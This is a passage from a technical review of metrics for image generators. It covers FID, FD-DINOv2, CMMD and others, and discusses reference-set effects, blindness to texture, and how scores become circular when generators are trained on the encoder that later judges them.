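Whether this matters for a particular generator depends on the shape of the real feature distributions. Inception was trained to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, so Jayasumana and colleagues expected its features to form many clusters instead of a single bell shape. Three standard statistical tests on 30,000 COCO photographs rejected the bell shape with near certainty. CLIP features failed the same tests, so FD-CLIP rests on the same false assumption as FID.

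With 30,000 pictures, a test can detect even a slight departure from a Gaussian, so a failed test does not show how much harm the assumption does. FID is still a valid comparison of means and covariances when the features are not Gaussian, but a low score then does not show that the distributions are alike. The assumption seems to have done little harm for the generators in the 2023 human ratings, since the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked them almost identically when computed with the same encoder.

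### When pictures improve but move away from the reference set

A worse FID for better-looking pictures can reflect a real move away from the reference set, as it did for Stable Diffusion on COCO. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, tested this by generating pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the captions or labels of six collections of real pictures, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, the network that predicts human preferences.

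FID improved with more steps when the reference set was FFHQ or CelebA-HQ, both collections of faces. It got worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and barely changed on MJHQ-30K, a collection chosen for its aesthetic appeal. The results still depended on the reference set when Lee and Pak replaced the Fréchet distance with KID's MMD or the Inception features with DINOv2's.

They attribute this to how tightly the real pictures cluster in feature space. On the face sets, FID closely followed precision, which measures fidelity. On ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO it followed recall more closely, so a loss of variety could outweigh better individual pictures. Their measure of clustering, based on the distance from each picture to its 80th-nearest neighbour, accounts for 71% of the variation between the six trends in FID and 83% for FD-DINOv2.

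Six collections are a small sample for this analysis, and the explanation does not fit all of them. COCO is slightly more tightly clustered than MJHQ-30K by this measure, yet FID worsened on COCO and not on MJHQ-30K. Lee and Pak suggest using concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, but Inception's lack of a suitable class causes the most trouble with portraits like those in FFHQ.

Lee and Kim looked more closely at what changes, by dividing the Fréchet distance into contributions from different directions in feature space. In the best pairing of real and generated points, which defines the Fréchet distance, let $T(x)$ be the partner of a real point $x$. The contribution of a direction $w$, a list of weights of total length 1, is the average squared gap between partners along it:

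$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(w^{\top}(x-T(x))\big)^2\right]$$

These contributions add up to the whole distance for any complete set of directions at right angles to one another. Suppose two sets of features have the same covariance, and their means differ by 3 in one of these directions and by 1 in another. The distance is then $3^2+1^2=10$, and the first direction contributes 90% of it.

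Lee and Kim measured an FID of 14.6, using COCO as the reference and 50 denoising steps. They then searched for the directions that contribute most to this distance. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%.

The main direction in Inception features has no label, so they used CLIP to interpret it. They listed 24 visual concepts, each described by opposing prompts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to select two groups of COCO photographs, the 10% that best matched each description. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave a direction for the concept. A weighted combination of a few of these directions matched the main direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match, and simple composition had by far the largest weight. Along this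 direction, the generated pictures lay 0.69 standard deviations from the COCO photographs, toward simple, single-subject scenes.

Lee and Kim attribute two thirds of the rise in FID between 15 and 50 steps to this direction, but that is a share of the net rise, because some directions raised FID and others lowered it. The 440 or so most important directions together added 1.62 times the net rise, and the remaining directions cancelled the excess. This direction therefore accounted for about two fifths of the increase before that cancellation.

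The label "simple composition" also describes only part of the main direction. The concept's own direction, measured separately, accounted for 39% of the rise in FID. The main direction is almost exactly the difference between the two sets' average features, and it probably mixes composition with other properties.

The corresponding direction in DINOv2 features made up 14.0% of the distance, and the generated pictures lay 2.2 standard deviations from the COCO photographs along it. The match with the named concepts was weaker, at 0.41. Lee and Kim checked DINOv2 only at 50 steps. Their result shows that the mismatch with COCO appears in both encoders' features, but not that the mismatch makes FD-DINOv2 rise as steps are added.

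They also repeated the Inception analysis on all six reference sets. More steps moved the average features in a similar direction each time, even though the captions differed. This moved the pictures further from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet but closer to the portraits, which usually show a single person. So the same change in the generator can improve or worsen FID, depending on the reference set.

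The rise in FID on COCO is therefore an error only if one reads FID as a measure of how good each picture looks. A mismatch with COCO could also have contributed to the Muse result, but it probably doesn't fully explain it, because CMMD used the same reference set and agreed with the raters. The mismatch also cannot explain why FID fell when Jayasumana and colleagues damaged actual COCO photographs.

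CMMD depends on a reference set in the same way. In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) developed a method that makes a diffusion model produce rare kinds of picture more often. They object that CMMD penalises this added variety, which is meant to move the output away from the training distribution. Their results, which include Vendi scores (higher means more variety), support this for two of the four generators.

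| Generator | CMMD before | CMMD after | Vendi score before | Vendi score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.550 | 0.609 | 13.45 | 13.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.546 | 0.566 | 14.13 | 14.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.755 | 0.719 | 12.70 | 13.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.604 | 0.571 | 12.21 | 12.43 |

The gains in variety are all smaller than the reported margins of error, so the table is a weak test of the complaint. CADS, an older method in the same comparison, is a clearer case. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the Vendi score to 14.80 and left agreement with the prompts unchanged, while CMMD worsened to 0.638. But the pictures may have become less realistic, which neither the Vendi score nor the measure of prompt agreement would detect. The complaint is sound in principle, and it applies equally to FID and FD-DINOv2.

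### Where FD-DINOv2 may misrank generators

If the distance can fail on any encoder, FD-DINOv2 should sometimes rank generators wrongly. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, present cases in which they believe it does. They compare it with the Chamfer distance, which measures how far each picture is from its nearest neighbour in the other set. For real features $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and generated features $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the two parts are

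$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\min_i\lVert y_j-x_i\rVert,\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_j\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert$$

The fidelity distance grows when generated pictures resemble no real picture, and the coverage distance grows when real pictures have no generated counterpart nearby, so lower is better for both. The table shows two pairs of ImageNet generators, all scored on DINOv2 features. Priming-L produces a picture in one step, and IMM takes a few.

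| Generator | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming-L | 88.1 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 108.6 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| IMM, 4 steps | 163.2 | 67.01 | 55.63 |
| DiT-XL/2, 50 steps | 168.7 | 62.20 | 54.82 |

In each pair, the generator with the better FD-DINOv2 is worse on both parts of the Chamfer distance. Vashist and colleagues conclude that replacing the encoder is not enough as long as the score relies on a mean and a covariance.

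The cases show that the choice of distance can reverse a ranking on DINOv2 features, but they don't show that FD-DINOv2 is at fault. No human raters judged these pairs, so the only evidence against FD-DINOv2 is the score that the paper proposes. Nearest-neighbour distances also have weaknesses. A generator can improve its fidelity distance by avoiding unusual pictures, which tend to lie far from any real one, and it can improve both its fidelity and coverage distances by copying the reference set. The coverage gap between Priming-L and DiT-XL/2 is only 0.18. Vashist and colleagues rescaled the features to the same length for the Chamfer distance but not for FD-DINOv2, so the two scores differ in more than the distance.

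Their degradation test is more informative because it keeps the DINOv2 features fixed and compares several measures on them. They compressed 5,000 internet pictures with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added increasing amounts of noise to the compressed versions and rebuilt the pictures. The originals were the reference set. Precision stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, although the damage became visible. The Chamfer fidelity distance rose steadily, from 31.4 to 35.0.

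Precision did not detect the damage because it measures only whether a picture's features fall inside a sphere around those of some real picture. In this test, each damaged picture's original was in the reference set, so its features could shift somewhat and still stay inside the original's sphere. Generated pictures have no such originals, so this test is unusually hard for precision. The DINOv2 features did change with the damage, but precision discarded that change by reducing it to a yes or no.

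### Texture and fine detail

A different objection is that no encoder trained to recognise what a picture shows will retain enough about how well it is made. Jia and colleagues put this in terms of information. They divide a picture into its content $x_s$ and its appearance $x_a$, such as texture and sharpness. The information that the features $\phi$ carry about the picture is then

$$I(x_s,x_a;\phi)=I(x_s;\phi)+I(x_a;\phi\mid x_s)$$

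Training for recognition increases the first term on the right, because the features must identify the content. It tends to reduce the second, because the network learns to give similar features to a sharp picture of a dog and a slightly blurred one. Many encoders then average their features over the whole picture, which also hides small local faults. Jia and colleagues argue that this applies to CLIP and DINO as well as to Inception.

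*Align & Invert* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged pictures, tested DINOv2 directly. It compared the DINOv2 features of 100 ImageNet photographs before and after blurring them or reducing their resolution. The features of each patch stayed close to the originals despite obvious visual damage. That stability is useful for restoring a picture, but undesirable for detecting blur in a generator's pictures. When Xu and colleagues removed fine detail from pictures, the features behind the usual scores also changed only slightly, while those of their own texture network changed much more.

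How much information about picture quality an encoder discards has to be measured by experiment. Jia and colleagues also cite a theorem that processing a picture cannot add information about its quality, and conclude that any encoder not designed for quality must lose some. That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem allows the loss to be zero. The theorem also applies equally to their own method.

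Their alternative uses a tokeniser, a network trained to compress a picture into a short code from which it can rebuild the picture. In principle, the code has to preserve appearance as well as content. The tokeniser turns each picture into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. Jia and colleagues count how often each token occurs in the real and generated sets, giving two lists of frequencies $h_r$ and $h_g$, and compute

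$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\lVert\sqrt{h_r}-\sqrt{h_g}\right\rVert$$

They do the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens and average the two results. The score ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for sets with no tokens in common. Its correlation with the HPDv3 ratings was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best feature-based score.

But training a network to rebuild pictures does not seem to be enough. When Jia and colleagues used tokens from VQGAN and an older network, which also learn to rebuild pictures, the error in predicting human ratings was about seven times as large and exceeded FID's. Changing the formula while keeping the best tokeniser had a much smaller effect. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for choosing the representation carefully than for the claim that compression codes are better than recognition features.

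Xu and colleagues built their texture score, TRIG, from the discriminator of a GAN trained on close-up textures. They then trained the discriminator to find regions of real photographs that they had blurred, covered with noise or stripped of certain details. They compared TRIG with human judgments in two ways. The first used RAISE, a dataset of ratings of how realistic pictures look, which they divided into 24 groups by rating. In the second, 24 people compared ImageNet pictures and chose the one with the more realistic texture. A good score should have a correlation close to −1 with the human judgments.

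| Score | RAISE | ImageNet textures |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| KID | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| CMMD | 0.04 | −0.68 |
| Gram-MMD on DINOv2 | −0.69 | −0.60 |
| TRIG | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| TRIG with the Fréchet distance | −0.59 | −0.60 |
| TRIG with MMD | −0.77 | −0.77 |

FID may have done poorly partly because the reference sets had only 1,000 pictures, too few to determine the covariance of 2,048 features. KID does not have that problem and still showed almost no agreement with people. On the ImageNet textures, CMMD did nearly as well as TRIG, and their margins of error overlap almost completely, so texture-blindness is worse in some recognition encoders than in others.

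Gram-MMD, a score by Napolitano and Nguyen, is the strongest evidence against dismissing such encoders outright. It takes features from DINOv2's inner layers and records which of them tend to occur together across a picture, a long-used way to describe texture. On RAISE, it agreed with people far better than CMMD did. DINOv2's inner layers therefore capture a good deal about texture, even if the summary that FD-DINOv2 uses loses much of it.

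The last two rows of the table change only the distance. TRIG's standard distance, which compares the two sets along many random directions, performed about as well as MMD, and the Fréchet distance performed clearly worse. Changing the network's training data mattered more. When Xu and colleagues started from a discriminator trained on ImageNet instead of textures, the correlation on RAISE went from −0.75 to 0.35, so the score tended to rank less realistic pictures higher.

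## Generators trained on the features that later judge them

The comparisons so far mostly assume that the generator and the encoder learned separately, but a generator can learn from the encoder that later scores it, or from a closely related one. Training then reduces the errors this encoder detects, while those it misses may stay the same or grow. The score can keep falling after the pictures have stopped improving, so it is no longer independent evidence of their quality. In the earlier portrait example, a generator trained to lower the seat-belt score could end up like generator P, with perfect seat belts and badly wrong faces.

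### An ImageNet classifier inside a GAN

This can happen by accident. In Projected FastGAN, the discriminator distinguishes real pictures from generated ones using features from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Training therefore pushes the generator to match real pictures on those features. The method trains much faster than an ordinary GAN and often reaches a much lower FID.

EfficientNet and Inception are different networks, but both were trained on ImageNet's labels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected that information about these labels leaks through the discriminator, helping the generator reproduce more faithfully the ImageNet classes that appear by accident in the real pictures. They compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on the FFHQ portraits, matching the two on FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly worse, but only FD-CLIP reflected this.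 Sauer and colleagues, who developed Projected GANs, had already found in a preference study that StyleGAN2's portraits were better and more varied.

The two GANs also differ in generator design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of EfficientNet. A cleaner test would train FastGAN with and without the classifier. Recall is also a weak control for variety, since it is normally computed with an ImageNet classifier too. Still, the result fits the human ratings of Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL, whose FIDs were also better than their realism would suggest. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the same leak can occur when an ImageNet classifier selects the training pictures or guides the sampling, but they did not test this.

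### Training directly on a Fréchet distance

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues used the Fréchet score itself as the training target. Every part of its formula is differentiable, so a program can in principle calculate how to change a generator's weights to lower the score. The obstacle is that an evaluation uses about 50,000 pictures, but a training step can handle only about a thousand. The covariance of 1,024 pictures shows no spread in at least 1,025 of Inception's 2,048 feature directions, however varied the generator's pictures are.

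Their method, FD-loss, estimates the distance from many recent pictures but calculates gradients only for the newest batch. One version stores the features of recent pictures in a queue. The default version keeps running averages of the mean $\mu$ and of $M$, a table of the average product of each pair of features:

$$\mu_t=\beta\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_t=M_t-\mu_t\mu_t^{\top}$$

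With $\beta=0.999$, each new batch contributes a thousandth of the estimate. The method treats the older averages as constants, so the gradient describes only how the 1,024 new pictures should change to bring the whole estimate closer to the real statistics. The method uses the real photographs only to compute a mean and covariance once in advance.

Yang and colleagues started with pMF-B, a small pretrained generator that makes an ImageNet picture in one step and had an FID of 3.31. Further training on the distance estimated from single batches worsened its FID to 3.84. Estimating the distance from a queue of 50,000 pictures instead gave an FID of 0.89, and using the running averages gave 0.81.

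With a queue of 500,000 features, many of the stored features came from outdated versions of the generator, which made the estimate less accurate. FID still improved to 1.22, but the Fréchet distance got worse on four of the five other encoders tested.

### How training on one encoder affects the others

Raw Fréchet distances have very different scales on different encoders. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the distance of the generated pictures $G$ from ImageNet's training set $T$ by the distance of 50,000 real validation pictures $V$ from the same training set:

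$$\mathrm{FDr}=\frac{\mathrm{FD}(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}(V,T)}$$

The validation pictures are ImageNet photographs held out for testing, and they score exactly 1 on every encoder. The table gives this ratio for pMF-B before and after training on different encoders. SigLIP2 is a newer encoder trained, like CLIP, on pictures and their captions.

| Training target | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FID |
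|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 3.31 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 1.64 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 4.89 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.42 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 7.71 |
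| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 0.94 |

Among the runs with a single target, each encoder's ratio was lowest when the generator was trained on that encoder's features. Training on Inception cut the Inception ratio by 76%, so the generator looked about four times better by FID, but it cut the DINOv2 ratio by only 26% and the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on DINOv2 made FID worse.

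Training a generator on one encoder's features can also improve its score under a related encoder. Training on ConvNeXt halved the Inception ratio, and training on Inception lowered the ConvNeXt ratio by about a third. The ConvNeXt in this experiment was first trained without labels but then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, which may explain the link. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 each raised the Inception ratio. An encoder can therefore fail to be an independent test of a generator that never trained on it, as seems to have happened with Inception and Projected FastGAN.

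CLIP gives the fairest comparison in the table because none of these runs trained on it. The CLIP ratio fell least after training on Inception. Among the single targets, it fell most after training on SigLIP2, the model in the table most closely related to CLIP. Surprisingly, training on MAE lowered the CLIP ratio more than training on DINOv2 did, even though MAE learned from ImageNet pictures without captions.

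Yang and colleagues also found that the generators trained on newer encoders drew objects with better structure than the one trained on Inception, despite their higher FIDs. They conclude that FID can misrank visual quality. However, they made this comparison by inspecting samples themselves, and the higher FIDs may be partly justified. The Inception Score was 232 for the real validation pictures, compared with 295 for pictures generated after training on Inception, 347 for DINOv2 and 399 for SigLIP2. The generated pictures may therefore have become more typical of their classes than real photographs are, as happens under strong guidance, which reduces variety. The published results for the DINOv2 and SigLIP2 runs include no separate measure of variety to settle this.

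### Generators that beat real photographs on FID

ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68. Several recent generators score lower without FD-loss training, including BAR-L at 1.01 and RAE-XL at 1.16. Training on Inception features lowered the best generators' FID to 0.72. By FID, images from these generators resemble ImageNet's training photographs more closely than the validation photographs do.

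People still chose real photographs more often than pictures from even the strongest generator in the study, a larger version of pMF with an FID of 0.77. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 participants, who saw two unlabelled grids of nine pictures from the same class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity. A tie counted as half a vote for each side. Participants also preferred FD-loss generators to the original ones in all three families.

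Those FD-loss generators were trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together. The votes therefore support training on several encoders, but they don't show whether people prefer images from a generator trained on DINOv2 to images from one trained on Inception.

Part of the validation pictures' score of 1.68 is sampling error, because any 50,000 pictures differ from the full training set. But generated sets of the same size reached 0.72, so sampling error probably explains less than half of that score. The rest fits the earlier hypothesis that Inception produces different features for photographs it trained on, which make up the reference set but not the validation set.

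Labels cannot fully explain ratios below 1. After training on the three encoders together, the larger pMF reached 0.35 on MAE, which learned without labels. Any encoder may give ratios below 1 once a generator trains on its features, although DINOv2's ratio stayed at 2.11 even when pMF-B trained on it directly.

### Averaging over six encoders

Yang and colleagues propose averaging the ratios over all six encoders in the table, a score they call FDr⁶. For the original pMF-B, it is

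$$\frac{1.98+1.93+10.13+13.81+31.03+23.30}{6}=13.70$$

Yang and colleagues trained nine generators of different designs and sizes on Inception features. All nine reached an FID between 0.72 and 0.79, but their scores on the average, FDr⁶, ranged from 4.86 to 22.48.

For the three generators in the JiT family, FDr⁶ got worse as FID improved. JiT-B went from an FID of 3.71 to 0.76, while its FDr⁶ rose from 15.65 to 22.48. (This training also turned JiT from a generator that needs many steps into one that needs a single step, a harder task than improving pMF.)

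A stress test raised pMF-B's learning rate a hundredfold and optimised Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score. The pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, yet their FID was 2.09, better than the original model's 3.31. The Inception Score reached 660, while FDr⁶ worsened, rising to 50.66.

However, the six encoders contribute unequally to the sum above. SigLIP2 and CLIP account for 54.33 of the 82.18 points, about two thirds, while Inception and ConvNeXt together account for less than 5%. Each encoder's ratio is divided by the distance between its features for the validation and training pictures, so a smaller distance gives the encoder more weight. If label-trained encoders produce unusual features for their own training pictures, this distance is too large and their ratios are too small.

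This weighting can change which generator ranks first. FDr⁶ ranks the generator trained on DINOv2 ahead of the one trained on Inception, by 8.47 to 10.81. On the four encoders that neither run used, the generator trained on Inception scores better with ConvNeXt and MAE, and the one trained on DINOv2 scores better with SigLIP2 and CLIP. A geometric mean of the six published ratios, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, reverses the order, at about 5.3 for Inception and 5.8 for DINOv2.

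Yang and colleagues do not present FDr⁶ as a substitute for human evaluation. They note that it depends on the choice of encoders and still compares only means and covariances. They also believe that none of the encoders they tested detects every flaw in generated images.

### Scores that improve while pictures get worse

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues introduced the term "Fréchet hacking" for improvements in the target score that do not improve the pictures. The clearest example is their noise experiment, described earlier, in which visible noise lowered pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 2.56, a 23% drop that would normally look like a substantial advance.

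Ordinary training can go wrong in a similar way. When Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

Their remedy, AdvFD, adds an encoder that keeps learning. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the distance and updating the extra encoder to increase it by finding differences that remain. Multiplying all the encoder's features by a number $c$ would multiply the distance by $c^2$ without finding any new differences. To prevent this, the method rescales the features so that those of the real pictures always have about the same spread in every direction. When Gao and colleagues left out this step, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69.

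They also report a score that averages only ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, because they trained on the other three encoders. This makes it possible to estimate how far the gains from FD-loss extend beyond its targets:

| Generator | Average over six encoders | Average over the three not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 13.70 | 11.82 |
| pMF-B after FD-loss | 3.50 | 4.49 |
| JiT-B | 15.65 | 15.06 |
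| JiT-B after FD-loss | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B after AdvFD | 3.92 | 6.03 |

For JiT-B, FD-loss lowered the six-encoder average by 65%, but the average over the three encoders not used in training fell by only 44%. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the unused encoders, but the six-encoder average overstates it because it includes the training targets. The three-encoder average is not fully independent either, because it includes CLIP, which resembles SigLIP2, one of the training targets.

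A discriminator that judges small patches of an image was not a reliable alternative. Adding one to FD-loss improved JiT-B's FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but worsened the average over the unused encoders from 8.45 to 8.90. Gao and colleagues show example images with cleaner textures from AdvFD, but their main results do not include human ratings.

### Generators that learn from DINOv2

The same concern now applies to FD-DINOv2, because many generators have been trained using DINOv2. When Stein and colleagues collected their human ratings in 2023, DINOv2 was only a few months old, and none of the generators they compared had been trained with it.

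The most common method is representation alignment, or REPA, which Yu and colleagues introduced. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes it, REPA takes the numbers inside an early layer of a diffusion model and aligns them with the DINOv2 features of the clean picture, patch by patch. In its usual form, the method adds this term to the training loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(y_n,\,h(z_n)\big)$$

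Here $y_n$ is the DINOv2 feature list for patch $n$, $z_n$ is the diffusion model's list for that patch, and $h$ is a small network that converts $z_n$ to the format of $y_n$. The term is lowest when $y_n$ and the converted $z_n$ point in the same direction. The method is still in use. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (November 2026) trains its models with REPA and DINOv2.

REPA shapes how the generator represents a noisy picture internally, which may help the generator produce better pictures in general. REPA is less direct than FD-loss because it never compares the DINOv2 features of finished pictures with those of real ones.

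FID is the more independent score here because REPA does not use Inception. *PixelDiT* (2025) reports an FID of 2.36 with REPA and 6.58 without it after 80 passes through the training data, and 1.97 with REPA and 4.33 without it after 160 passes. REPA therefore also gives a large improvement on a score that does not use DINOv2's features.

A representation autoencoder relies on the encoder more heavily, because its diffusion model works in the feature space of a frozen encoder, often DINOv2. The autoencoder trains only a decoder, which turns those features back into pictures. When the encoder is DINOv2, the generator learns to produce realistic DINOv2 features, which is close to what FD-DINOv2 measures. The two differ because the generator works with features for every patch, while FD-DINOv2 runs DINOv2 again on the decoded picture and uses one list of features for the whole picture.

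### How much FD-DINOv2 may favour them

Yang and colleagues published results for each encoder on SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, with and without REPA, which allow a rough measurement of REPA's effect. All six ratios should fall by similar proportions if REPA improved the images generally, but the ratios for encoders other than DINOv2 should barely change if it improved only what DINOv2 features capture.

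| Encoder | Ratio without REPA | Ratio with REPA | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 7.89 | 4.27 | 46% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.02 | 1.22 | 40% |
| SigLIP2 | 16.14 | 9.87 | 39% |
| Inception | 1.26 | 0.85 | 33% |
| MAE | 5.62 | 3.85 | 31% |
| CLIP | 17.69 | 12.65 | 28% |

The DINOv2 ratio fell most, as expected if the score favours generators that learned from DINOv2. But the ratios for the other five encoders also fell, by 34% on average, which is about three quarters of the DINOv2 fall. A 34% fall would have left the DINOv2 ratio at about 5.2 instead of 4.27.

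That difference is large enough to affect rankings. FlowAR-H, which did not learn from a pretrained encoder in this way, has a DINOv2 ratio of 4.68, so it ranks behind SiT with REPA on FD-DINOv2. With CLIP features it ranks slightly ahead, at 12.49 against 12.65.

The two versions of SiT do not form a controlled experiment, because the version with REPA applied guidance during only part of the sampling, while the other applied it throughout. There is also only one generator of each kind, so the extra fall on DINOv2 could be chance.

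Dividing each generator's DINOv2 ratio by its CLIP ratio extends the check to more generators. The lower the result, the better the generator does on DINOv2 relative to CLIP. Among the multi-step generators that work in a compressed space, the average is 0.40 for the five that did not learn from a pretrained encoder and 0.33 for the six that did, which again suggests a modest advantage for the second group. However, JiT-H, which works directly on pixels and did not learn from a pretrained encoder, has a lower result of 0.21, so generators can differ this much for other reasons.

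RAE-XL, a representation autoencoder built on DINOv2, shows how much the choice of encoder can matter. It has a lower ratio than BAR-L, which builds pictures from discrete tokens, on three of the six encoders:

| Generator | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | Inception | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAE-XL | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 7.87 |
| BAR-L | 3.29 | 4.20 | 6.60 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 5.98 |

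RAE-XL would be the clear winner on FD-DINOv2 alone, but BAR-L scores better with CLIP and both label-trained encoders. RAE-XL also has the same DINOv2 ratio as pMF-B after direct training on FD-DINOv2, although nobody trained RAE-XL to lower that score. But RAE-XL's advantage over BAR-L is larger on SigLIP2 than on DINOv2, so training on DINOv2 features cannot fully explain the result. People would have to compare the two generators' images directly to show which ranking is right.

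A related encoder may also provide an advantage. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, built a generator called LV-RAE on features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They compared it with two other generators, without guidance:

| Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| VA-VAE | 2.23 | 74.3 |
| LV-RAE | 2.42 | 58.2 |
| SVG | 3.47 | 130.4 |

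LV-RAE, which generates in a space built on DINOv3 features, has a 9% worse FID than VA-VAE but a 22% better FD-DINOv2. Liu and colleagues chose FD-DINOv2 because earlier work had found it more reliable than FID, but that finding may not hold for a generator built on a close relative of DINOv2. The comparison with VA-VAE does not isolate the effect of using pretrained features, because VA-VAE's developers also aligned its compressed space with a pretrained encoder. SVG also generates in a space built on DINOv3 features but has by far the worst FD-DINOv2 of the three, so using such features does not guarantee a good score.

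Some researchers have begun to account for this problem. Seri, Malnick and Avidan (2026), in *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models*, tested a way to start sampling closer to real pictures that match the prompt. One of their generators, SeFi-Image, works partly in a DINOv2-based space, and their method also makes its adjustment there, so they call CMMD the more independent score for this generator.

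On COCO, the two scores disagreed: the new method improved FD-DINOv2 slightly, from 475.1 to 470.6, but worsened CMMD from 0.559 to 0.602. The generator's DINOv2-based space may not explain this disagreement, because FID, which uses neither DINOv2 nor CLIP, also improved, from 37.32 to 31.60. Both versions also use the same generator, so any advantage from that space should largely cancel out, and only the change to the starting point could favour one version.

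### CLIP can lose its independence too

Switching to CLIP does not solve the problem permanently, because REPA also works with other encoders. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared CLIP and DINOv2 as REPA's encoder for a text-to-image generator. CLIP gave a slightly better FID, 4.42 against 4.67, so developers have a reason to train with it. FD-CLIP and CMMD would have the same weakness for generators trained with CLIP that FD-DINOv2 has for those trained with DINOv2.

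*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) trained the generator SiT-L/2 separately with eight encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and two versions of DINOv3. The version trained with DINOv2 had a better FID than the one trained with CLIP, 9.61 against 10.6.

Generators like these would allow a much cleaner test of circularity, since they differ mainly in the encoder used to train them. The published comparison of the eight generators uses FID and other scores based on Inception. Scoring the same images with FD-DINOv2 and FD-CLIP would show whether generators have an advantage when scored with the encoder used to train them, and human ratings would show how much of that advantage people can see.

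## Faces, medical scans and other pictures unlike ImageNet

An encoder can misjudge a generator because of how the generator was trained, and may also do so because of what its pictures show. ImageNet has no classes for faces, retinas or tissue samples, but the evidence only partly supports the idea that Inception-V3's features suit such pictures least. There is even less support for the idea that an encoder trained on faces or scans suits them better.

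### Early warnings from faces

Soon after FID was introduced, Liu, Wei and colleagues published what they believed were the first examples of it contradicting human judgment, in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They damaged 10,000 celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection in three ways: adding random noise to every pixel, covering seven of the 64 squares in a grid with a colour taken from the face, or cutting the portrait into 16 squares and making two random swaps.

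By human judgment, the noisy portraits were the best and those with swapped squares were the worst. FID gave the reverse order, with 75.9 for noise, 74.3 for covered squares and 70.9 for swapped squares.

Liu and colleagues then replaced Inception with an autoencoder, a small network trained on the portraits to compress and rebuild pictures. Its distances followed the human order. They also tried the discriminator of a trained GAN, but its distances gave the same wrong order as FID, falling from 122,466 for noise to 28,557 for swapped squares. The task a network learns on faces therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it was trained on them.

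The three FIDs are within five points of each other, and the amounts of damage were arbitrary, so slightly stronger noise might have changed either order. Liu and colleagues made the same argument against using FID on bedroom pictures but did not test it.

The 2019 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* includes a small test in which 12 participants judged three GANs trained on CelebA. The Inception Score, MMD and FID all failed to match the participants' judgments. With only three generators, the test shows little more than that the problem was worth studying.

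Morozov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation*, looked for one encoder that would suit many subjects. They re-ranked recent GANs on standard datasets other than ImageNet, using features learned without labels, such as SwAV's, to compute FID, precision and recall. They found the new rankings more reasonable and the Inception rankings often misleading. In some cases the SwAV version of FID also agreed better with human judgments of visual quality. Borji adds that these self-supervised features often gave stable scores with fewer pictures.

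The proposal had some influence. *StudioGAN* (Kang, Shin and Park, 2022) included SwAV among the encoders in its evaluation software and used it in a large benchmark of GANs. However, SwAV agreed relatively poorly with the human ratings collected in 2023.

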